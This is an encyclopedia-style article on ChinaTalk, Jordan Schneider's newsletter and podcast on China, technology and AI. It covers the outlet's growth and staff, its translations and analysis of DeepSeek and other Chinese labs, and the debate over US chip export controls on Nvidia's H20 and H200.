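# ChinaTalk: Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast on China, technology and AI

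## What ChinaTalk is and how it grew

ChinaTalk is an American newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. Jordan Schneider founded it while he was a graduate student in Beijing and still edits it. The newsletter is published on Substack, and the podcast appears about twice a week. ChinaTalk describes itself on its website as a "hybrid think tank and media outlet". Its staff analysts write research on Chinese companies and policies, and Schneider interviews officials, historians and chip industry analysts.

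ChinaTalk says on the same page that its readers include White House officials, staff at every relevant US agency and in Congress, executives at Fortune 500 companies, and more than two hundred subscribers from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. It also says that half the podcast's listeners live outside the United States. The page is a pitch to advertisers, so ChinaTalk has a reason to present its audience favorably.

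Much of the coverage assumes some background in trade law. Export controls are government rules that forbid or require a licence for selling certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Here the goods are AI chips and the tools that make them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In October 2022 BIS set out to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips, according to its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Chips above the rules' thresholds then needed a licence that BIS was unlikely to grant. Since January 2026 BIS has judged applications for some of these chips case by case, according to a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*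 (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a later rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that extends the licence requirement to chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute (computing power for training and running AI models) to companies headquartered in China. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so chip controls don't stop it from crossing borders once its makers have released it.

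### From a dormitory to a small think tank

Schneider earned a history degree at Yale and then a master's in economics at Peking University's Yenching Academy, where he started the podcast in a dormitory room as ChinaEconTalk. An early author page at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes him as the show's Beijing-based host. The early newsletter consisted of weekly translations of popular technology articles from WeChat, the Chinese messaging app on which companies and bloggers also publish. AI was an early topic. When the Sinica Podcast network took on the show, it released a joint episode, *Introducing the ChinaEconTalk Podcast*, in which Schneider discussed China's AI ambitions with Jeff Ding, a researcher who was translating Chinese writing on AI for his own newsletter.

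Schneider's day jobs have covered much the same subjects as ChinaTalk. *Jordan Schneider*, his fellow profile at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, lists jobs at the hedge fund Bridgewater, the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In 2021 he joined the Rhodium Group, a research firm. His subjects there were China's technological rise, US-China technology relations and the effect of Chinese technology policy on the wider economy, according to *Jordan Schneider*, a profile from UNAM, Mexico's national university.

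ChinaTalk remained a side project through these years, with fairly few resources. According to ChinaTalk's *2021 Year in Review* (2021), Schneider was putting out five podcasts and three or four newsletters a month with one part-time editor. He paid contributors at least $100 a column, about as much as one episode earned from automatically inserted ads. Listenership had been flat all year. Guests in mainland China were hard to get. Most academics never replied, several who had agreed to appear backed out, and the show had one mainland guest in twelve months.

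His answer to that last problem was to read more. With fieldwork and interviews becoming scarce, he argued in the same review, outsiders are left with speeches, party newspapers and policy announcements, but they have far more of that material on China than they ever had on the Soviet Union. He counted perhaps two dozen academics and analysts outside the intelligence agencies who could decipher such documents and who argued about them publicly in English, and he wanted a few hundred. His model was a Yale undergraduate seminar on ancient Greece, where so few sources survived that students could read nearly all of them and argue with the professor as equals.

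Schneider went full time in 2023, after what ChinaTalk (2023) calls "six years of nights and weekends". Paid subscriptions did not yet cover one full-time salary, so advertisers and two philanthropic backers made up the difference. Angela Shen joined as the first full-time analyst in 2024. Schneider became a father that August and spent the autumn on leave, while the others kept publishing. In the ChinaTalk (2024) round-up, he wrote that ChinaTalk was "not a one-man band anymore".

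In January 2025 Schneider announced a "ChinaTalk Institute" that would grow into a full think tank. By his estimate, "maybe three people" were then writing full time in English about China's AI industry. ChinaTalk had two full-time employees and hoped to have at least five by the middle of the year (ChinaTalk, 2025), but hiring went more slowly. At the end of the year Schneider named four analysts he had hired, Lily Ottinger, Irene Zhang, Nick Corvino and Aqib Zakaria, and complained that a lack of money was still limiting the team. This was partly his own choice, since he accepts only grants without conditions. He thinks project funding pushes think tanks into long reports that are out of date before anyone finishes them.

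The website now lists five people, including Schneider, and does not use the name Institute. Ottinger is managing editor. Zhang, who was writing for ChinaTalk by 2023, covers AI in China, politics and culture. Zakaria works on semiconductors, robotics and industrial policy, and Quinn Ennis, a physics graduate, works on supply chains and energy. ChinaTalk also publishes freelancers and pseudonymous contributors. Reletter's *ChinaTalk*, a directory entry from November 2026, lists 18 authors in all. One of them, Corvino, now also does research for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

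A new grant paid for another round of hiring in August 2026, which ChinaTalk ran as a contest with $50,000 to give away. Entrants submitted up to three ideas, with a paragraph on each, and the editors promised $250 and feedback for those they liked. Salaries for entry-level researchers start at $100,000. Staff may live anywhere except mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

### The audience in figures

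The numbers below are ChinaTalk's own, from its year-end reviews and announcements.

| Date | Newsletter subscribers | Newsletter editions in the year | Podcast episodes in the year | Audience per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | – | – | – | about 10,000 downloads |
| End of 2023 | 30,000 (free) | 145 | over 80 | – |
| January 2025 | 50,000 | – | – | – |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 | over 150 | about 100 | 10,000–15,000 listens, YouTube included |
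| Mid-2026 | 75,000 | – | – | – |

Most of ChinaTalk's growth has been in its newsletter, whose mailing list more than doubled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The podcast's audience per episode has risen modestly since 2021, and some of that rise may come from counting YouTube. Schneider predicted this in 2021, when he wrote that podcasts do not go viral, since listeners have to go looking for them.

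ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025) reports that subscribers grew 60% during the year to 65,000, which implies a start of about 41,000, but the January announcement already gave 50,000. The list may have jumped that month, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek became world news, or the two figures may measure different things. An outside directory, Play Podcasts' *ChinaTalk*, supports the reported number of episodes, listing 103 for 2025, but the subscriber and listening figures come only from ChinaTalk.

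Schneider compares ChinaTalk's 65,000 subscribers with 35,000 for the next-largest think-tank newsletter on Substack, and with the roughly 200,000 email subscribers that the Council on Foreign Relations, Brookings and the Atlantic Council each report after two decades of collecting addresses. ChinaTalk's list is large for an outfit with a handful of staff, regardless of what share of subscribers open the emails.

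### Formats and regular guests

The oldest format is the annotated translation, which presents a Chinese article or discussion in English with commentary for outsiders. Schneider's favourite from 2021 was an article from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr about HSMC, a would-be chipmaker. HSMC's promoters, some with no more than a high-school education, persuaded a district government to invest billions of yuan, hired a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and obtained an advanced lithography machine before the venture collapsed. The DeepSeek translations that later brought ChinaTalk much of its attention follow the same format.

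Staff analysis also draws on Chinese documents, but the analyst makes the argument. Ottinger's long piece on AI in Chinese schools, excerpted in ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026), quotes ministry instructions in English alongside the Chinese, then compares them with what schools can afford. One school in Gansu province reportedly spent two-thirds of its budget on internet fees to meet a connectivity requirement and had nothing left for maintenance.

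Travel reports are looser, such as Corvino's on Egypt and its new capital city, and Ottinger's from Kyrgyzstan and from a ten-day tour of Chinese AI labs. The editors say they were slow to see the value of this kind of reporting because what a writer learns on a trip often proves useful only later.

Schneider prepares hardest for the podcast's long interviews, and has spoken of reading five books for ninety minutes of conversation. In 2023, when he began to wrap up an interview with Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, after an hour, Matheny said he had set aside two hours.

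Schneider also records emergency episodes within days of a policy event, usually with specialists. He concedes that he can add little to newspaper coverage of a diplomatic visit, but when the news is technical he can find people who understand it and give them time to explain. In 2023 he told listeners he had probably made more emergency episodes than he needed to. In 2025 he made ten, twice the previous year's number, most of them on export controls and tariffs. A recent one appeared on 16 November 2026, the same day as the 132-page BIS rule it covered. The guests were Chris McGuire and Julian Gewirtz, who had both worked on President Biden's National Security Council.

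A fairly small group of guests returns often. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, co-wrote a series on American chip research with Schneider in 2021 and by April 2026 was helping to host episodes on drones and quantum computing. In 2025, Miller and Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, discussed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to stay within the limits of the October 2023 US rules. Kevin Xu, author of the newsletter Interconnected, discussed the implications of DeepSeek with Schneider early that year and also sits on a panel called *Are We Cooked?*, about the state of America. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explained Huawei's unexpectedly advanced phone chip in 2023, appeared repeatedly through 2025, and returned in November 2026 after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

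Schneider has said, "I don't want ChinaTalk to be about my takes", and guests do much of the arguing. The headings can make it unclear whose opinion is being presented. In the mid-2026 list of ideas, one heading is the unqualified claim that China has no interest in confronting the US Navy, which is the opinion of the strategist Edward Luttwak, interviewed below it. Lawfare, a national-security law site that redistributes the podcast, has a notice on its *ChinaTalk* page that it has no editorial control over the podcast.

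### War, history and industrial policy

ChinaTalk covers much more than AI. Chinese elite politics was an early staple, which Schneider let lapse for a while because little happened that surprised him. He returned to it when Xi Jinping began removing his generals. Jon Czin, for many years a China analyst at the CIA, has been on more than once to discuss the purges. After Zhang Youxia, one of China's most senior generals, was purged in January 2026, Schneider asked Czin what it meant for Taiwan. Czin replied that Xi must feel fairly secure about China's surroundings to remove so much of his own high command. He thought Beijing saw an American president with little interest in Taiwan and a Taiwanese president in trouble at home, and so could wait for the island's 2028 election.

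ChinaTalk also covers Taiwan in its own right. Around the January 2024 election, Nicholas Welch, then an editor at ChinaTalk, interviewed a deputy head of Taiwan's National Security Council and academics in Taipei and at Stanford. Later that year, Arrian Ebrahimi interviewed the technology journalist Lin Hung-wen in Mandarin about the origins of the island's chip industry. Lin traced the industry from factories making Christmas lights in the 1950s through technology transfer from the American company RCA, and described no master plan.

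In April 2026, Cat Buchatskiy of the military research group Snake Island explained how Ukraine came to build drones on such a scale. The navy had to turn to sea drones because its inherited fleet was in such disrepair, and software engineers from civilian firms moved into defence work. Schneider also has a regular defence panel, Second Breakfast, which began in 2025 with three US Army veterans, went weekly that September and is now called WarTalk. ChinaTalk first used the new name on 16 March 2026 for an episode on AI and nuclear weapons with different guests, but the panel continued as Second Breakfast into early April. Then Schneider, in *WarTalk*, opened a discussion of the Iran war by announcing that the show had been "rebranded from Second Breakfast".

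ChinaTalk also devotes episodes to history. In two long ones, Sergey Radchenko discussed *To Run the World*, his book about Soviet foreign policy, and argued that leaders in Moscow and Beijing sought prestige abroad to make up for weakness at home.

Industrial policy is closer to ChinaTalk's core subjects. Schneider counts among his main work of 2024 an article with Ebrahimi on how to set up the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the research body funded by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States. Robotics became a regular subject the same year, when Shen wrote about China's aim of leading the world in humanoid robots by 2027 and about the government's view of robots as a remedy for an ageing population. A 2026 article on the stock-market listing of Unitree, China's best-known robot maker, reported that customers outside research accounted for nearly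 70% of the company's earnings from four-legged robots but only a little over a quarter of its earnings from humanoids.

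## Translating and explaining Chinese AI

The clearest example of ChinaTalk's method is its translation of an interview with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek. Waves, an offshoot of 36Kr, first published the interview in Chinese in July 2024. ChinaTalk published the English version that November, according to its *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. Two months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and became famous worldwide.

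### The interview with Liang Wenfeng

In their introduction to the interview in *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's editors review DeepSeek's technical record, explain that Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, pays for the lab, and tell readers what to look for. Within the interview, they print the original Chinese after phrases that lose something in English. For example, Liang calls using internet-era logic to predict how AI will make money "a pointless exercise", and the Chinese beside it is 刻舟求剑, an idiom from a story about a man who drops his sword from a moving boat and notches the side to mark the spot. Readers who know the story can see that Liang meant, more specifically, that the old reference points have moved.

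Bracketed notes identify people and companies, but Schneider also uses one to give his own view. It follows Liang's remark that a new design for the model's attention mechanism began as one young researcher's idea. Schneider comments that AI differs from chipmaking because a sharp person in their twenties can advance the field without a doctorate and years in industry, and that China has many such people. The note carries his name, so readers can tell that the view is his and not Liang's.

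The attention design cut the memory a model needs to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design takes. It helped lower the cost of running DeepSeek's V2 model to one yuan per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure text), about a seventieth of the cost for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their prices. Liang said he hadn't expected this, since DeepSeek had simply worked out its costs and added a small profit.

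He also said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad. Most were new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, or people a few years out of university. Anyone with an idea could use the company's chips without asking permission.

Liang was frank about how far behind China was. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and getting less out of their data doubled it again. He said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money because its problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", but it took billions of dollars from investors in 2026. He also promised that DeepSeek would not become closed-source. He was still keeping that promise two years later, when DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash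 model in September 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it.

### Checking the editors' additions

The introduction cites a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and the H20. ChinaTalk adds that this would be "orders of magnitude more compute power" than the 10,000 older A100 chips the company admitted to. SemiAnalysis repeated the 50,000 figure in January 2025 and broke it down into roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s (an earlier version for China) and 30,000 H20s. Because SemiAnalysis is Patel's own firm, this doesn't independently confirm his guess. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model reports a training run on 2,048 H800s, which sets a minimum for the company's chip count but doesn't establish the total.

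The comparison with the A100s exaggerates the difference even if Patel was right. An H100 performs about three times as many operations per second as an A100, and an H20 performs less than half as many as an A100. Based on the SemiAnalysis breakdown, DeepSeek would have had about eight times the compute of 10,000 A100s. It would have had about sixteen times as much if all 50,000 chips had been H100s.

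A translator's note probably gives the wrong source for a metaphor. The interviewer mentions that some people call DeepSeek the industry's catfish, and Liang replies that it became one by accident. According to the note, this is probably a reference to *Blossoms Shanghai*, a Wong Kar-wai television drama in which catfish symbolise market disruptors because they are cannibals. A likelier source is the "catfish effect" (鲶鱼效应), a stock expression in Chinese business writing that long predates the drama. In the story, fishermen put a catfish in a tank of sardines, and the sardines survive the voyage because they have to keep swimming. Chinese commentators applied the expression to Tesla when it built its Shanghai factory. In the interview it means that DeepSeek had forced complacent rivals to compete, which fits the price war under discussion.

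Other errors are smaller. The introduction lists GPT-4 Turbo among DeepSeek's "open weights rivals", though OpenAI never released its weights. Waves had translated a remark by Jack Clark of Anthropic into Chinese, and the English version translates it back once as "unfathomable geniuses" and once as "inscrutable wizards". None of these errors changes what Liang says about chips, hiring or money.

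ChinaTalk also made DeepSeek sound more obscure than it was. In *DeepSeek*, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated a closed-door discussion among Chinese researchers and investors, and wrote that China's AI community had rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. But the Liang interview describes China's largest technology companies cutting their prices in response to DeepSeek in May 2024.

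### The leaked minutes

In August 2026 ChinaTalk returned to Liang with much weaker source material. Its essay *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses minutes leaked the month before, supposedly from a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. The essay presents him as a man with little interest in products and one conviction, that machines that learn continuously will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. DeepSeek even considered closing its consumer services in 2025, but kept them running because their users were so loyal.

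The minutes may well be genuine, but nobody had established that. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *梁文锋不满投资人泄露内部文件，DeepSeek新一轮融资或暂停* (2026) called them "suspected" minutes when it reported that they had surfaced on 23 July. Bloomberg had not confirmed the remarks and DeepSeek had not answered its questions, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). The same report said that Liang suspended a funding round because the leak annoyed him, which suggests that at least some of the text was accurate but doesn't confirm any particular line. The essay hedges many lines with "apparently" but doesn't mention Bloomberg's caution, and it says little about the fact that Liang wanted money from the people he was speaking to.

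The essay goes well beyond the text in its account of DeepSeek's income. Liang reportedly said that businesses bring in most of the revenue. Companies that run DeepSeek's free models on their own machines pay nothing, so the essay reasonably infers that the paying ones must be buying access to models on DeepSeek's servers. It then says that R1 earned $562,027 on an average day in early 2025, which would come to about $205 million a year. DeepSeek had called the daily figure theoretical because it priced all traffic at R1's full rate, when many users paid less or nothing. A headline from The Information puts DeepSeek's revenue at $70 million as of July 2026, ten times the 2025 level, so 2025 revenue was probably nearer $7 million. DeepSeek would need a very strong second half to reach the hundreds of millions of dollars in business revenue that Liang reportedly gave for 2026.

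Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also reportedly said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware.

The essay says the dangers of AGI "never come up" in the four hours. But the minutes are a summary, and a note-taker writing for investors might have left such a discussion out. The investors' questions were mostly about training on Chinese chips. Still, the observation is consistent with ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview, which pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention safety.

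### The national-champion forecast

ChinaTalk claims one successful forecast about DeepSeek. In February 2025, *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens*, by an anonymous contributor called Code Smith, asked what would happen if the Chinese government adopted the lab as a national champion. Smith listed five risks: closer scrutiny of Liang, political interference in the lab's culture, loss of independence, complacency from easy money, and a backlash abroad. The article called itself speculative and noted that the evidence of state involvement was flimsy. In its mid-2026 list of ideas, ChinaTalk said that national-champion status was "strangling" DeepSeek in the ways it had predicted.

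The evidence was the lab's V4 model, which came out in April 2026 after long delays. DeepSeek's researchers put it three to six months behind the best models in their technical report. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) assembles translated reports from Chinese journalists and bloggers to explain why. A 36Kr reporter described a serious training failure in mid-2025, while DeepSeek was adapting to different chips and its staff disagreed about direction. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, listed important researchers who had left for Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. ChinaTalk uses these reports to argue that DeepSeek bore more of the burden of proving that Chinese chips work than any other lab, and that it lost money and staff as a result and probably had the failed training run for the same reason.

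The link to the chips is plausible. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, also describe pressure from inside and outside DeepSeek to build on Chinese hardware, and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. But Smith's five risks don't include a forced change of chips, unless the general warning about government directives covers it, and Smith lists help with chip supply as a possible benefit. ChinaTalk's two accounts from 2026 are also hard to reconcile. In April it contrasted DeepSeek with labs that relied on smuggled chips, but in August it reported Liang saying that DeepSeek could get noncompliant chips and needed Huawei less than its rivals did.

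Money is a simpler explanation for the departures. Smith expected DeepSeek's fame to bring rich offers that would tempt its staff, but discussed this separately from the government. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that DeepSeek wanted outside money to stop labs with higher valuations from poaching its researchers. ChinaTalk partly blames Liang, who spent the year after R1 on research and built no business that could pay for it.

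Smith also named four signs of state involvement to watch for, and one has clearly appeared. The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek's first outside round, which raised $7 billion by June 2026. The state has not gained control in return. Liang kept full voting rights, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest from a Georgetown University project. Another sign, privileged access to compute, is doubtful if Huawei gave larger companies more chips. As for government contracts, many public bodies connected R1 to their systems in 2025, but ChinaTalk considers much of this a fad.

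DeepSeek then recovered. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that V4.1-Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on benchmarks in September 2026, though early outside tests pointed to good value for money more than a clear lead in ability. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了* ranked DeepSeek first among Chinese labs again. The suspended funding round resumed and closed in October at $15 billion, nearly twice the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), and the company was preparing to list its shares early in 2027. Smith was right that fame would lead others to poach DeepSeek's staff and would draw the company closer to the state. ChinaTalk's later claim that this closeness was stifling the lab looks wrong.

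### Qwen, Z.ai and the trade in Claude access

ChinaTalk covers other Chinese labs less closely. For *The Z.ai Playbook* (November 2025), Schneider, Irene Zhang and Lily Ottinger interviewed Zixuan Li of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, about the Chinese AI industry. In the V4 article, a Chinese blogger complains that a shortage of compute for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) was holding back Z.ai's excellent GLM-5.1.

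A translated panel discussion from early 2026 gives the gloomiest view from inside the industry. The former technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, gave about a 20% chance that the world's leading model would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that "already very optimistic". According to ChinaTalk's summary, the panel argued that success with open models could not make up for a widening gap with closed American ones. ChinaTalk's heading attributes this opinion to "China's top AI leadership", which is a broad claim to base on one panel.

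Money is part of the problem. Nick Corvino and Schneider, in an analysis quoted in the V4 article, estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into Z.ai and its rival MiniMax, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. They expected more Chinese labs to stop releasing their weights, and said they would be very surprised if the state spent billions to keep open models going. Within about two months the national AI fund had invested in DeepSeek, although it is unclear how much of the $7 billion came from the fund.

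*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, by frequent ChinaTalk contributor Zilan Qian, examines how developers in China use Claude despite Anthropic's restrictions on access there. Qian found that Chinese companies were reselling access through entities in Singapore at a 90% discount, and that new workarounds appeared each time Anthropic tightened its rules. Customers' conversations with Claude became training data for Chinese models, so the trade may help Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the customers.

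### Safety, censorship and jobs

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) is the fullest recent piece on how a Chinese researcher sees the risks of AI. It translates a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek's chips. Liu expects AI to match or surpass that work within a year. Liu argues that slowing down would be useless because other companies' models would end Liu's career anyway, and so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

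Liu sees two possible futures. One is communism, with much higher living standards. In the other, a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it and wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. In this account, concentrated power is a greater danger than AI escaping human control. The passage on communism breaks off with a joke that anything more might not get past the censors.

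ChinaTalk's earlier article *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* considered whether Beijing would keep tolerating open models. In early 2025, China's generative AI rules gave no specific guidance to developers of open models. The article found that officials had supported open-source software for decades, mostly to reduce dependence on foreign companies. Schneider doubted that this support would last once a model could help one person shut off a city's electricity, and pointed out that China doesn't let civilians buy guns. His doubt has not been borne out so far, since DeepSeek still releases its weights.

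The same article ends with what may be an example of censorship. Schneider gave R1 the text and asked for a poem about it. R1 replied in Chinese that it hadn't learned to think about such questions and would rather discuss mathematics or code. R1 wrote the poem when Schneider gave it ChatGPT's summary of the article instead.

Qian tried to explain why people in China seem much keener on AI than Americans. In Stanford University's *2026 AI Index Report*, more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with fewer than 45% in the United States. Qian attributes much of this to a fear of missing "the last bus", which people learned in earlier economic upheavals, when adapting was the only response society accepted. Another ChinaTalk piece reported that Chinese courts had ruled against companies that fired workers because AI could replace them. Officials still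 worry about unrest, and indebted local governments have little money to help people who lose their jobs.

Little of ChinaTalk's output is about safety in the narrower sense, such as how labs test for dangerous abilities or keep control of their models. Its AI page lists twelve posts from September to December 2025, and none has "safety" in its title. Titles are a rough guide, since the guests that autumn included Anthropic's head of national security policy and Helen Toner, a well-known writer on AI risk. But none of the twenty ideas in the mid-2026 list is about safety in this sense either.

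### ChinAI and other translators

Jeffrey Ding, who appeared on Schneider's early podcast, has published the newsletter ChinAI since 2018. In a typical issue, he summarises one Chinese article and links to a full English translation in a public document, so readers can check his summary against the whole text. The Liang interview gave ChinaTalk's readers much the same opportunity, but the V4 article consists of excerpts within ChinaTalk's own argument. This format lets the editors present several Chinese views together within days of a release, but readers who can't read the linked Chinese sources have to rely on the editors' choice of passages.

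Others cover the same material. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* presents the January 2025 meeting that ChinaTalk also translated, and warns at the start that the meeting was private. ChinaTalk put its version behind a paywall. ETO covers far more Chinese articles but gives most of them a single sentence.

AI now does some of the translating. ChinaTalk used Claude Opus 4.7 to draft the translations in its V4 article, then edited them. In *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, Peng (2026) has an AI agent compile and write most of a weekly digest, then checks and edits it.

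## The argument over chip exports and the count of China's compute

Liang Wenfeng's complaint that DeepSeek lacked chips resembles the argument for American export controls. Schneider and most of his chip guests think compute is the largest advantage the United States has in AI, that China can't soon match it alone, and that Washington shouldn't let China buy the chips to close the gap. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an episode from autumn 2025, Chris McGuire reasoned that a country's compute is the number of its chips multiplied by their quality, and that China is behind on both. Schneider called this "very compelling".

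McGuire based his comparison on the companies' own plans. Huawei did not expect to match Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100, until late 2027, and Nvidia's 2027 chip would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. If Nvidia made 7 or 8 million chips in 2027, Huawei would need about 200 million to equal them. It would have to make them without the most advanced lithography machines, which China can't buy, and with little high-bandwidth memory of its own. Schneider added a reason not to expect China to repeat its success in solar panels and electric cars, which is that its Western rivals in those industries were weak or uninterested, while Huawei is competing with the best-funded supply chain in the world.

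### The H20 and the H200

ChinaTalk ran an article called "Ban the H20" in March 2025, according to its semiconductor index, and the Trump administration stopped sales of the chip the next month. The administration reversed that decision in July. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia would hand over 15% of its H20 revenue and called the chip obsolete. Lennart Heim and Chris Miller joined Schneider that week for ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, where Heim explained why he disagreed with Trump's description of the chip.

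The H20 does about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as the H100, so it is a poor chip for training. But its memory bandwidth of four terabytes per second is higher than that of the H100 or any Chinese chip. Bandwidth matters most in inference, because a model has to read its stored values from memory repeatedly as it generates text. Models that reason at length before they answer had therefore made the H20 more useful than it was when Nvidia designed it. Labs also use text from these models to train the next model.

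Heim worried more about quantity. Forecasters expected Nvidia to sell China a million H20s, while the Commerce Department thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. By the conversion rates ChinaTalk adopted in 2026, a million H20s do about as much arithmetic as 200,000 of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best chip. The H20s would have about six times the combined memory bandwidth, so Heim's case is strong for inference but has little bearing on training.

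The million chips don't seem to have arrived. Chinese agencies warned of hidden kill switches and summoned Nvidia. Schneider took this partly as bargaining and didn't think it would stop Alibaba from buying. By October Huang was saying that Nvidia was "100% out of China" (Fortune, 2025), and ChinaTalk's later count includes no H20 sales after April.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip. The same day, prosecutors in Texas announced that they had intercepted $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the decision, Schneider's guest, Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called it "a disaster". He expected the chips to go first to China's army and intelligence services, and the rest to help Chinese labs overtake American ones. Schneider complained that the United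 States had received nothing new in return.

The administration called its policy of selling China older chips and keeping the newest ones at home "strategic obsolescence", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing replied that the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China. That is about right compared with the H20, but on paper the H200 does only about 1.3 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's 910C. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle view, calling the decision a sharp break whose importance would depend on what the administration did next.

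The supply of Nvidia's chips to China has depended at least as much on Beijing as on Washington. The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, says that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping without giving a reason. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland. That is less than 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute.

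The disaster has not happened so far, for a reason close to one Schneider joked about in December. He said China's Ministry of State Security might prevent it by deciding that the chips were a CIA plot, though he thought this unlikely. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are still a large reserve, and would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate if Beijing changed its mind.

Huang, who lobbied for the sales, is back in charge of Nvidia. The board rehired him at Trump's request, according to The Long Game's *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (2026), and he was due to testify in Congress on 3 December.

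### The case for selling

Huang mainly argues that Chinese developers should build on American technology. While they use Nvidia's chips, they write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. That leaves Huawei with fewer customers to fund better chips and fewer programmers to find faults in its software. Export controls push companies such as Tencent into helping Huawei, even though they would rather buy the better product. Mueller concludes in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is creating the rival it fears.

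Heim replied that China would build its own chips anyway. Making Huawei's phone chips helps its manufacturing partners improve even when nobody buys its AI chips, and Chinese companies already hedge because Washington has cut them off before. McGuire added that Beijing can reserve enough of the market to absorb every chip Huawei makes and let Nvidia supply the rest. Nvidia's sales would then give China more compute without taking customers from Huawei.

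Alperovitch went further and said that Chinese companies could leave CUDA in days or weeks. DeepSeek's trouble adapting to different chips in 2025 suggests otherwise, and Heim treats switching as a real burden, though one that a company faces only once. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is better evidence against Huang, because by keeping 600,000 chips waiting at the border, the government is stopping its companies from becoming dependent on them. The refusal doesn't refute Mueller, who can answer that Beijing learned to behave this way from years of American controls.

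Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called the H200 sales "A Good Decision". He argues that selling China chips made in Taiwan lowers the risk of war, because an invasion would destroy TSMC factories that Chinese companies rely on. If those companies were cut off, losing the factories would mostly hurt America and its allies.

Schneider thinks chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding on war, after the state of the army, politics in Taipei and whether America would fight. He also finds it bizarre to think a leader would start a world war because China was missing out on AI. That second reply answers a cruder claim than Thompson's, which is that the controls remove a reason for restraint. Miller gave a better answer, that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China go into phones and computers, and the controls don't restrict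 that trade. But this answer would fail if Washington took up another idea McGuire and Schneider have discussed, threatening to cut off the car maker BYD's supply of TSMC chips in a trade fight.

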